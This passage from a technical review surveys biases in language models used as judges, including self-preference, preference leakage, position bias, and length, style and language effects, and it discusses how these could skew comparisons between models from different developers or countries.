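|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, one Mistral model was trained on the judge's answers, and a second was trained on the first model's answers. The judge's preference for the second model was almost as strong as for a model trained directly on its own answers. In the family tests, the judges from the same series were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and those from older series were GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The drop to 2.8% with the older judges may not be due only to a more distant relationship. Those judges may also have been less consistent,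 which would pull their verdicts towards 50% and lower the score.

Since the score compares two judges on the same students, differences in the students' quality can't produce it. But it depends heavily on which two judges are compared. With the Qwen students, the score was 27.9% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 21.9% for Llama and Gemini, but only 1.7% for GPT-4o and Llama. With the Mistral students, the score for GPT-4o and Llama was −0.1%. These low scores may mean that neither GPT-4o nor Llama favours its own student, or that the two have similar preferences and each favours both students equally. The score can't distinguish between these explanations, and in the second case a third model's student might be at a disadvantage against both.

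The score depends heavily on how the student learns. It was 23.6% when students copied the teachers' own text, 5.2% when they learned from the teachers' choices between pairs of answers, and −2.7% when they only saw four of a teacher's answers in the prompt. This suggests that students pick up the bias mainly from the form of the text and less from the teacher's standards, though the last two methods may also change students less overall.

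When Li and colleagues mixed a teacher model's answers with human-written text or other models' output, the leakage score rose with the teacher's share. They found no threshold below which leakage disappeared. Leakage was greater in the smallest student models. It was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and stronger on writing and programming.

The judges were poor at recognising their students. When asked which of two answers came from its student, GPT-4o was right 52% of the time, Gemini 44% and Llama 30%. Yet a small classifier that the researchers trained to tell the three students apart was 82% accurate, where guessing would give about 33%. The text therefore carries clear traces of the teacher, and judges seem to respond to these traces without being able to identify their source. The results fit familiarity better than recognition as an explanation for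 the bias.

To find out which traces matter, Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-8B, rewrite the answers to remove one kind of feature at a time, and used the newer Gemini 2.0 as a judge.

| Leakage score | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Without their style | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Without their formatting | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Without their wording | 11.2% | 18.2% |

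Removing style or formatting cut the score by roughly a quarter to a half. But rewriting both students' answers with one model also makes them more alike in general, which could itself reduce disagreement between the judges. The table therefore gives an upper limit on how much each feature contributes.

There is little evidence yet on how much leakage affects public rankings. The Vicuna models, which were trained on output from OpenAI models, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as judge, than in a ranking based on human votes. GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher. The comparison includes only three Vicuna models, so it is weak evidence that leakage affects rankings.

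### Style and shared training data

Chen, Wang and colleagues also used rewriting to study self-preference. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style, either attractive or humorous, and measured the DBG score again. This score is the win rate a judge gives itself minus the win rate an outside panel gives it. They dropped DeepSeek-V3 from the panel for this test.

In the attractive style, the untuned Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. In the humorous style, the score of the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.4 to 5.9, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 2.0 to 1.2. The changes for the two large models are too small to mean much.

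The large drop for Llama 3.1 8B may have come from better answers rather than a change in the judge. If the judge is mostly guessing, its score depends on how good its answers are. Rewriting that raised the win rate those answers deserve from 31% to 43% would then cut the score from 19 to 7. Chen, Wang and colleagues checked that rewriting had preserved the meaning by showing that numerical representations of the texts overlapped before and after, but that check would not detect a change in quality.

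In a second experiment, the researchers trained two models from different developers, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on the same 200,000 conversations. Llama's DBG score fell from 10.5 to 2.1, and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1. The chat versions released by Meta and Alibaba, which had different training, scored 6.1 and 7.6 respectively. This looks like the reverse of preference leakage. Models that learn from the same text write and judge more alike, so neither is likely to favour itself much over the other. They might still share a bias against a third model, which the experiment could not detect.

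Chen, Wang and colleagues also measured attention in two judges, the untuned and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Attention weights determine how much each part of the input affects the model's processing. Each version gave more attention to its own answers than the other version did. The judges therefore processed the two sources differently, but this result doesn't establish that the difference changed any verdict. Both versions also gave more attention to the chat model's answers, which were better, so attention may partly reflect quality.

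### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about three simple changes to a test.

| Explanation | Hiding the names | Having an unrelated model paraphrase both answers | Giving the judge the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | Little change if the wording reveals the author | Large drop | Bias remains where the key leaves room for judgment |
| Familiarity | No change | Large drop | Bias remains where the key leaves room for judgment |
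| Shared mistakes | No change | No change, because the mistake survives | Bias mostly disappears, if the judge follows the key |
| Preference leakage | No change | Drop, to the extent that style carries it | Little bias on questions with one right answer, more on open ones |

Hiding the names is a sensible precaution, given how the GPT models responded to false labels, but it isn't enough, because self-preference and family preference both appeared in experiments where the names were hidden.

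Paraphrasing the answers usually reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, which suggests that style accounts for part of the bias and content for the rest. The result may also depend on which model does the paraphrasing. If that model is related to the judge, every answer it paraphrases will become more familiar to the judge, so paraphrasing only one of the two answers could create a new bias.

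Shared mistakes may explain part of Qwen2.5-72B's self-preference, but not Llama 3.3 70B's. When Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes with the same wrong final answer, Qwen's self-preference shrank, while Llama's grew.

Evidence about answer keys is harder to interpret. Lelièvre and colleagues found no meaningful self-preference when judges graded short answers against a list of correct ones, but short answers leave almost no style to recognise or find familiar, so every explanation predicts that result. A better test would use long answers that reach a wrong conclusion. A researcher could paraphrase half of them and have judges grade them all with and without an answer key. If only the key removed the self-preference, that would point to shared mistakes, whereas if only paraphrasing removed it, that would point to recognition, familiarity or leaked style.

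## Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Unlike the biases discussed so far, it does not depend on who wrote the answer. Researchers detect it by showing the judge each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. Suppose the judge picks answer X when X comes first. If it picks X again after the swap, its verdict is consistent. If it picks Y, it has chosen whichever answer came first, and the pair counts as a reversal. The reversal rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks a different winner after the swap.

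### Noise or order-following

A reversal doesn't prove position bias, because a judge that can't decide between two answers will sometimes change its verdict anyway. Awuni and colleagues use a simple calculation to separate the two. Suppose position has no effect, and the judge picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time, independently. It names different winners if it picks its preferred answer in one order but not in the other, which can happen in two ways:

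reversal rate from noise = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is 18% when p is 0.9 and peaks at 50% when p is 0.5, where the judge chooses at random. The average over a mix of easy and hard pairs can't exceed 50% either.

Now suppose the judge ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability q. It reverses if it picks the first place both times or the second place both times:

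reversal rate from order-following = q² + (1 − q)²

This rate is 50% when q is 0.5 and rises towards 100% as q approaches 0 or 1, so a rate clearly above 50% is a sign of order-following.

In the experiment with four model families, the judges reversed on 55.4% of pairs overall. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen. Solving the second formula for Gemma gives a q of about 0.88 or 0.12. The four judges together picked the first answer 77.8% of the time, which suggests the higher value is correct. For Yi, q is about 0.63.

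The 88% figure is based on the assumption that content never affects Gemma's choice, which can't be quite right, but a different assumption gives almost the same result. If Gemma always picks the first answer on 78.8% of pairs and judges the rest consistently on content, it picks the first answer 78.8% + 10.6% = 89% of the time.

The 50% ceiling applies only when a reversal means a change from one winner to the other. Some researchers also count a change to or from a tie. By that definition, a judge choosing at random among three verdicts would change its verdict two thirds of the time. Llama 3 8B exceeded that rate in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), with inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs.

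A rate below the ceiling, like those of Llama and Qwen, could come from noise, position bias or both. Repeating the question without swapping the answers helps to tell them apart. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, did this with Qwen 3 8B on JudgeBench, a set of pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The judge's verdicts matched its own majority verdict 98.7% of the time when the order stayed the same, but it reversed on 36.7% of pairs when the order changed. So little noise can't explain that many reversals, even though the rate is well under 50%. A developer who only repeated the question in the same order would have thought the judge very reliable.

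*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that a simple classifier could predict reversals in four judges using only their internal activations during the first comparison. Reversals are therefore concentrated in recognisable pairs. This doesn't show whether the reversals come from noise or order-following, since the activations might only indicate that the judge is undecided.

### How much it varies

Norman and colleagues measured reversal rates for 17 judges, including several leading models from early 2026. The table includes eight of these judges. Its last column, calculated from the published consistency figures, gives an upper limit on how often two runs in the same order would be expected to disagree.

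| Judge | Reversals, MT-Bench | Reversals, JudgeBench | Disagreement without a swap, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | up to 2.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | up to 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 8.5% | up to 7.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | up to 6.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.8% | 18.8% | up to 12.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% | up to 12.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% | up to 12.2% |
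| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% | up to 2.6% |

On JudgeBench, swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdicts of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 about as often as repeating the same prompt might have, so there is no clear sign of position bias. This is a large improvement on GPT-4, which in 2023 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. Most of the weaker judges did worse on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, probably because JudgeBench's questions are harder for them.

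The same leading models did much worse on a more subjective task. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising, had judges compare versions of answers. Swapping their order changed an average of 27% to 32% of verdicts across six criteria for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and 21% to 28% for GPT-5.4. On one criterion, GPT-5.4 changed about half its verdicts. Norman and colleagues also counted changes to and from a tie, so counting them doesn't explain the higher rates here. The low rates in the table apply only to tasks like theirs.

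Judges can also reverse their verdicts often when the answers are long. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs of creative writing pieces and pairs of medical reviews that ran to thousands of words. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reversed on 62.0% of the creative writing pairs, which is clear evidence of order-following. GPT-5.2 reversed on 46.0% of the creative writing pairs and 55.6% of the medical pairs. The second figure is above the ceiling, but it comes from at most 180 pairs, so chance could account for the excess. Kimi-K2.6 reversed on only 10.6% and 23.3%, respectively. Qwen3-32B reversed more often on both tasks with its thinking mode on. Norman and colleagues turned reasoning off or limited it where they could, so their figures don't show whether it helps other judges.

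Judges seem to be most sensitive to order when two answers are close in quality. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) found this pattern across 15 judges and more than 100,000 comparisons, and found that answer length had little effect. But their measure of closeness partly guarantees the pattern. They measured the quality gap by how far a candidate's win rate was from 50%, and they counted every inconsistent pair as half a win. A candidate whose comparisons often reverse therefore ends up near 50%, whatever the quality of its answers. The pattern is still plausible, because a small position bias can decide a comparison only when the judge has no strong preference.

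Similar answers don't always produce position bias. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges given two identical answers declared a tie every time. Position bias appeared only when one of the answers had what looked like citations. The option to declare a tie may prevent position bias when answers are identical, but not when they differ superficially.

The direction of the bias also varies. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second answer when comparing summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026). Of the 908 comparisons that the study classed as affected by order, it chose the second summary in both orders in 794 and the first in both orders in only one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary, by 273 to 27. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small test, it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4 leaned slightly towards the second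 answer on MT-Bench and towards the first on software development tasks.

A judge can look unbiased on average even if its choices often depend on the order of the answers. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini had almost no overall preference for either position, but it reversed its choice on 13.7% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers were swapped. In *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a test of spoken conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a small but statistically significant preference for the answer in the top position, choosing it 52.4% of the time, while human judges had no clear lean.

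### Order effects without a pair

Scoring one answer at a time prevents bias from the order of the answers, but position bias can still arise from the grading scale. A typical prompt describes what each score from 1 to 5 means, and the judge may favour a score because of its place in that list.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether the order of score descriptions affects the scores that six open judges give. Each judge graded each answer ten times with the descriptions in different orders, so that every score appeared equally often in every position. A judge that ignored the order would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-oss-20B favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger GPT-oss-120B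 was close to even. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, didn't remove the bias, and neither did more reasoning effort in the two GPT-oss judges.

When a judge scored an answer on several criteria in one prompt, the order of the criteria also affected the scores. Moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score by as much as 0.80 points on a five-point scale. The shift averaged between 0.21 and 0.53 points, depending on the judge and dataset.

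Both kinds of bias affect every candidate if all the prompts use the same order, so they act somewhat like leniency. They can still change close results. Xu and colleagues compared rankings based on ten different orders of the score descriptions with those based on one fixed order, and the top candidate changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Ties probably explain part of that, because a fixed order tends to give the same whole-number score each time, while averaging over ten orders produces finer scores that separate tied candidates.

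Similar effects appear in Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more recent leading model. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) tested models on sorting texts into ordered categories, a task much like choosing a score. Reordering the labels changed 10% to 20% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, while noise alone changed 2% to 8% (both ranges are 95% confidence intervals).

### When order favours one side

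Position bias favours one model over another only if its answers appear in the preferred position more often. If two models are equally good and a judge picks the first answer 88% of the time, a model whose answers always come first wins 88% of comparisons. The effect would be much smaller with a better judge. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, with GPT-5.5 as the judge, the win rate of answers with citations differed by 2.7 points between the two orders, so always using one order would have shifted it by about 1.35 points from their average.

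The position a judge prefers depends on the judge and the task, so the judge's developer may be the only party that knows which position to ask for. A fixed order that looks arbitrary to one state could give the other an advantage.

Randomizing the order of the two answers keeps position bias from favoring either model on average, but the bias still makes the comparison less sensitive. Suppose a judge chooses by position alone on half of all pairs and judges the rest fairly. A model that should win 60% of comparisons then wins 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 60% = 55%. Its lead over an even result falls from 10 percentage points to 5, so detecting it with the same confidence takes about four times as many pairs.

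A judge's tendency to follow answer order can also be mistaken for family preference. Awuni and colleagues found that a Gemma-only panel disagreed with a balanced panel of all four families on 58.3% of comparisons, whereas a Qwen-only panel disagreed on 22.1%. Much of Gemma's figure, which looks like extreme favouritism, probably comes from how little its choices depended on the answers.

### What averaging the two orders hides

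Researchers usually deal with position bias by having the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results. If the judge picks a different answer when the order is swapped, the pair counts as a tie. This cancels out verdicts based only on order, but it can also hide a real preference. Suppose that in 100 pairs, a judge slightly prefers the answer from a model in its own family but has a stronger preference for whichever answer comes first. It picks the first answer every time, so the related model scores 50%, the same as if the judge had no family preference.

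The loss can be large. In *WARP* (2026), 46% of Claude Sonnet 4's comparisons ended as ties after the swap, though some may have been genuine. Averaging the judge's probabilities across both orders, instead of its verdicts, keeps more information. If a judge gives an answer a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, the two verdicts conflict and produce a tie, but the average of 60% still shows a preference. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that using probabilities raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on one benchmark from 68.9% to 74.2% when it reasoned before choosing, but barely changed GPT-4o's. Many commercial providers don't reveal these probabilities.

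Awuni and colleagues found a family preference of 6.7 points overall and 21.1 points on pairs with the same winner in both orders. Reversed pairs dilute the overall preference, but this explains only part of the gap. If dilution were the only cause, the 44.6% of pairs without a reversal would show a preference of about 15 points (6.7 ÷ 0.446). The rest of the gap must come from selection, since the remaining judges and pairs are not a typical sample.

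Keeping only the pairs in which a judge picks the same answer in both orders can exaggerate its preference, even without position bias. Suppose a judge picks the answer from its own model family 60% of the time, independently in each order. It picks that answer in both orders for 36% of pairs and the rival answer in both orders for 16%, so its family wins 36 ÷ 52 = 69% of the pairs kept. Dropping the other pairs nearly doubles the apparent preference, from 10 to 19 percentage points above an even split.

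## Length, style and language bias

A judge has length bias if it scores longer answers higher than shorter ones of the same quality. It has style bias if, at equal quality, it scores answers higher for their tone, formatting or confidence, or for being in a particular language. Both biases are responses to features of the text, so a judge can have them without preferring any model or developer. They can still raise one developer's scores relative to another's, because models differ in how they write.

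Suppose developers A and B have equally good models, but A's model writes longer answers. A judge that picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time gives A 60% of the wins. If every judge has this bias, comparing judges reveals no family preference, even though A's lead comes from length rather than quality. If only A's judge has the bias, A wins 60% of the time with its own judge and 50% with B's. This looks the same as a 10-point family preference, although A's judge would favor long answers from any model equally.

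A researcher can test whether a judge favors model A for its longer answers by lengthening model B's answers without improving them. If A's lead disappears, the judge was responding to length. Adjusting for length statistically takes less work. The family preferences measured by Awuni and colleagues and by Spiliopoulou and colleagues remained after such an adjustment, so length explains little of them.

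### When extra length is real quality

People also tend to prefer longer answers, sometimes with good reason. In the spoken-conversation tests by Du and colleagues, human listeners chose the longer answer 56.5% of the time, 12.9 points more often than the shorter one. The gap was 17.3 points for Alibaba's Qwen-Omni-Turbo, 14.2 for GPT-4o Realtime and 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Du and colleagues conclude that model judges overvalue length more than people do, but only two of the three models had a larger gap than the human listeners, and the confidence intervals for Qwen-Omni-Turbo and the listeners overlap. The answers also differed in quality, so some of each preference for length may be justified. Very short answers did badly in these tests, but beyond a certain minimum, extra length often added only repetition.

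*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis that split win rates into two parts, how desirable an answer is regardless of its length and how much information it carries. Longer answers won mainly because they carried more information. But the review also cites findings that verbose answers are often less accurate, and that GPT-4 tended to prefer long answers even when they were wrong.

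To isolate the effect of length, researchers pad an answer with words that add no information. The padding prompt in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) specifies sentences that are relevant but redundant, with no new information and no change of style. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which shares its title with the position-bias study by Shi and colleagues, uses 50 expansion pairs, in which the longer answer is mostly filler, and a set of truncation pairs, in which the longer answer is more complete. A judge influenced only by length would prefer the longer answer in both sets, while a judge influenced only by quality would prefer it only in the truncation pairs.

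Three of the judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of truncation pairs, so they could recognise a more complete answer. They also favoured the padded answer in expansion pairs, with scores of +0.24, +0.40 and +0.44, where zero means no preference. Some of that preference may be fair, since elaboration can make an answer easier to follow even if it adds no facts.

Some models favour short answers instead. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, which score another model's answers during its training. On school mathematics problems with known answers, four of the five picked the correct solution more often when it was concise than when it was verbose. A Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI picked it 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. DeBERTa, an older kind of model, showed the opposite pattern, with 49.5% for concise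 solutions and 83.7% for verbose ones. A developer whose model writes concisely would therefore have an advantage with four of these reward models and a disadvantage with DeBERTa.

Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether length bias persists in newer judges. Norman and colleagues measured a length bias of at most 0.010 in each of 21 judges on MT-Bench, and below 0.005 in 17 of them. They used one grading prompt and one formula, and they warn against generalising from the result. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* changed the answers themselves and found that verbosity biased all five of its 2026 judges. I trust the second method more because it varies length directly.

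### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Length bias was large enough to distort AlpacaEval, a widely used leaderboard. GPT-4 Turbo judged each candidate's answers to 805 instructions against its own answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, its win rate fell to 22.9%.

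Their correction is a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from three things:

probability that the candidate wins = σ(model + φ × tanh(d) + instruction)

As before, σ is the logistic function. The model term measures how good the candidate is compared with the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some tasks being harder for the baseline than others. The length difference, d, is the candidate's length minus the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so each further increase in length matters less. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this candidate.

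After fitting the equation, the researchers set d to zero and recalculate the win rate. This predicts how often the candidate would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. If φ is 0.5 and the other two terms are zero, an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's wins 59% of the time, and an answer two standard deviations longer wins 62%. The length-controlled win rate is 50% in both cases.

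The correction changed the leaderboard a good deal:

| Candidate | Length compared with baseline | Original win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 29.0% | 40.4% | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 76% | 26.5% | 36.6% | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 66% | 21.4% | 32.7% | 10 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 56% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 20 |

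Commercial models mostly rose, and open models trained on human feedback fell furthest. Their developers may have targeted AlpacaEval and learned that long answers scored well.

The 20 places gained by the June 2023 GPT-4 show how length bias can hide a family preference. The model's short answers lowered its original rank, even though the judge was also an OpenAI model and might have been expected to favour it. If the judge did have a family preference, the original ranking would have shown little sign of it.

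The new ranking also correlated better with the public votes on Chatbot Arena (0.98 across 38 models, up from 0.94), although the improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Human voters may have a length bias too, so agreement with them doesn't prove that the correction removed the right amount of bias.

The regression doesn't distinguish filler from substance, so the correction may take away credit a model deserves for writing more on questions where it has more to say. After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo still scored 41.9% when told to be concise and 51.6% when told to be detailed. Either some length bias remained or the concise answers left out something useful.

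A developer could also exploit the correction by truncating its model's weak answers, so that the regression attributes their low scores to length. Dubois and colleagues limit this by keeping φ slightly closer to zero, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before length.

### Formatting, authority and majority claims

A good style test changes how an answer looks or sounds without changing its content. This is difficult because adding a heading or a citation also makes the answer longer. When *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests biases other than length, it uses only pairs where the worse answer is at most twice as long as the better one. This excludes extreme cases, but length could still affect the results.

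*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests whether judges choose wrong answers that are presented better than right ones. In its formatting test, wrong answers to mathematics problems have typeset equations and step headings, while right answers are plain text. In its authority test, wrong answers cite invented studies and institutions. A third test gives wrong answers a more confident tone. Each test has 500 examples, rewritten by Llama 3.3 70B. Because the rewriting changes both answers, a judge's wrong choice could be due to the better presentation of the wrong answer or the worse presentation of the right one.

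The most detailed recent figures on the size of such effects come from Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*. They gave nine models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, and added a cue to the prompt. One cue claimed that 87% of respondents had chosen a particular wrong option, and another that leading professors had endorsed it. A third added irrelevant information, a useful comparison because it lengthens the prompt without strongly supporting any option. The table shows the accuracy of six of the models.

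| Model | Irrelevant information | Majority claim | Expert claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 97.0% | 87.5% | 82.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 95.0% | 86.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.5% | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.5% | 83.0% | 66.5% |
| GLM-5 | 89.5% | 72.5% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.5% | 77.5% | 50.5% |

Compared with irrelevant information, the majority claim lowered these models' scores by 8.5 to 17 points and the expert claim lowered them by 15 to 43. The expert claim had the larger effect in all nine models. Each figure comes from 200 answers, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

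These models were answering questions, though, and the claims were in the prompt. A judge might give less weight to the same claim in a candidate's answer, so the figures show how susceptible the models are but not how many points a candidate could gain by citing experts.

In another test from the study, which was closer to ordinary judging, the models chose between two answers after the user had expressed a preference for the one that human annotators considered worse. Only GPT-4o picked the answer the annotators preferred more than half the time (58.5%), and Qwen2.5-7B did so 24% of the time. Annotators can be wrong, but random choice would have matched them 50% of the time. A prompt that hints at the result its author wants can therefore do more harm than any feature of the answers.

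The newest judges resist some of these cues. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, claims of majority support did not bias any of the five judges from 2026, but cited authority and emotional tone still did. The effect of tone depended mostly on the text. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none. Because the judges share this weakness, averaging their verdicts would not remove it, and comparing judges, the usual way to detect family preference, would miss most of the effect.

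### The same answer in another language

Language can affect a score even when the content is identical. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had four judges score the same answers from 1 to 5 in 23 languages, using professional translations. The average score was 3.20 in Italian, 3.25 in English, 3.33 in Chinese and 3.71 in Hindi. Languages with less text on the web tended to score higher.

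The gap between English and Chinese scores was only 0.08 points, but it varied between judges. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored the Chinese versions 0.18 points higher and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored them 0.17 higher, so the American and Chinese judges favored Chinese by almost the same amount. M-Prometheus, a model trained for multilingual judging, scored the Chinese versions about 0.25 points lower.

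Small shifts in scores can matter a lot when there is a pass mark. The researchers also tested four reward models and set each one's pass mark at its median score. The share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. One answer accepted a loaded question about free speech. A reward model scored the English version −4.51, below the pass mark, but gave the Ukrainian version 3.57, which passed. The model ranked this answer below a better answer in both languages, so comparing answers within one language would not have revealed the problem.

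Language bias is leniency towards answers in a particular language. It gives no candidate an advantage if all answer in the same language, but it can determine which candidate wins if one answers in English and the other in Hindi.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues scored only the worse answer from each pair, which may explain why lower-resource languages received higher scores. *MM-Eval* (2024) found that judges score poor answers too generously in these languages and good answers too harshly. Scores move towards the middle because the judge is less able to tell good answers from bad ones. A strong model could therefore lose points in a language where a weak one gains them.

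Direct comparisons between languages give a different picture. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, had seven judges choose between a right and a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, with one answer in English and the other in one of 14 languages. The prompt told the judges to ignore the language. The measure is:

English preference = accuracy when the right answer is in English − accuracy when it is in the other language

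Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when the English answer is correct and 70% of the time when the other answer is correct. It then picks the English answer 80% of the time when that answer is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. If the two cases are equally common, the judge picks the English answer 55% of the time, although it should do so only 50% of the time. An English preference of 10 points in accuracy therefore raises the English win rate 5 points above the correct level.

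Most of the judges favoured English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in another language, Aya Expanse 32B still nearly always favoured English answers, M-Prometheus nearly always favoured answers in that language, and some other judges' preferences varied by language. The judge's familiarity with the text, as measured by perplexity, explains only part of this. M-Prometheus tended to prefer answers with lower perplexity (a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4), but language still affected its preference when perplexity was equal, with a large effect for Yoruba and a small one for Chinese.

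*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) compares English and Chinese more closely, using 419 pairs of answers in which one follows the instructions better. Four judges compared each pair in English and then in Chinese. In a separate test, they compared the better answer with its translation, which should be a tie. The last two columns show how often they chose one version instead of calling a tie.

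| Judge | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese | Verdicts that changed | Chose English version | Chose Chinese version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 14.2% | 2.6% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 11.1% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 11.1% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

All four judges were less accurate in Chinese, but none preferred the English version of the same answer. If a tie counts as half a win, the Chinese version won 56.2% of comparisons judged by Claude Haiku 4.5 and between 50.5% and 51.5% of those judged by each of the other three. DeepSeek, the Chinese judge, favoured Chinese the least, though Gemini's result was almost identical.

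Some of the changed verdicts may have causes other than language bias. GPT-4.1 Mini translated the answers and could have altered their quality, although leaving out 19 suspect translations reduced the share of changed verdicts only slightly. Yin also did not measure how often a judge changes its verdict when it is given the same prompt twice.

The two studies differ on direction partly because Yin allowed ties. A judge that has to choose may do so by language when it can't tell which answer is right, whereas a judge that can declare a tie doesn't have to. The studies also used different judges. Models show preferences between languages outside judging too. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) found that models given conflicting information tended to ignore the Russian version and, in very long texts, to favour the Chinese one.

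### Short answers and an answer key

Most of these biases depend on the candidate having some freedom in how it answers. A candidate that must reply with a number or a name can't pad its answer, add headings or cite professors. If the judge sees the candidate's full reasoning, length and style can still influence it, though the answer key should limit how much. Expert claims worked in the multiple-choice tests because the models had to work out the right option themselves. A judge with the key doesn't have to do this unless it overrules the key, which Lee and colleagues found some judges do.

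Of these biases, language bias is the most likely to remain. Most judges tested by Zhou, Luo and colleagues favoured English even though the answers were already short. Those judges had no answer key, and having one would probably reduce the bias. But if the key is in English, the judge has to translate a Chinese answer before matching it, and may reject a correct answer because a name appears in an unfamiliar form. A key in the language of the answer avoids this problem. With such keys, the judges in the literacy benchmark by Lelièvre and colleagues agreed even more often on Kiswahili answers than on English ones. Answers written in digits need no translation.

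## Would a judge built in one state favour that state's model?

When an American judge compares an American model with a Chinese one, self-preference or family preference may bias the result if the judge and the American model share a developer. If they come from different developers, any unearned advantage must come from something American models have in common. National favouritism is the extra credit a judge gives models from its own country beyond what self-preference and family preference explain. Researchers have found almost none in ordinary judges on technical questions. The risk is greater on political questions, and tests of ordinary judges can't rule out favouritism in a judge whose developer has deliberately tuned it to favour one side.

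The argument for expecting national favouritism has four steps:

1. Judges give unearned credit to their own answers.
2. They give some of the same credit to other models from their developer.
3. Models from one country are more like one another than like the rival country's models.
4. This likeness affects verdicts on the questions in the test.

Steps 1 and 2 are true of some judges. Awuni and colleagues found a family preference of 6.7 points in open-ended comparisons, while judges with an answer key have shown little or none. A judge that shares a developer with one of the candidates therefore has a conflict of interest, whichever country it comes from. A national bias is harder to establish. GPT's answers would have to be more familiar to Claude than Qwen's are, or Claude would have to share more mistakes with GPT than with Qwen, and the reason would have to be that Anthropic and OpenAI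 are both American.

### Separating country from developer

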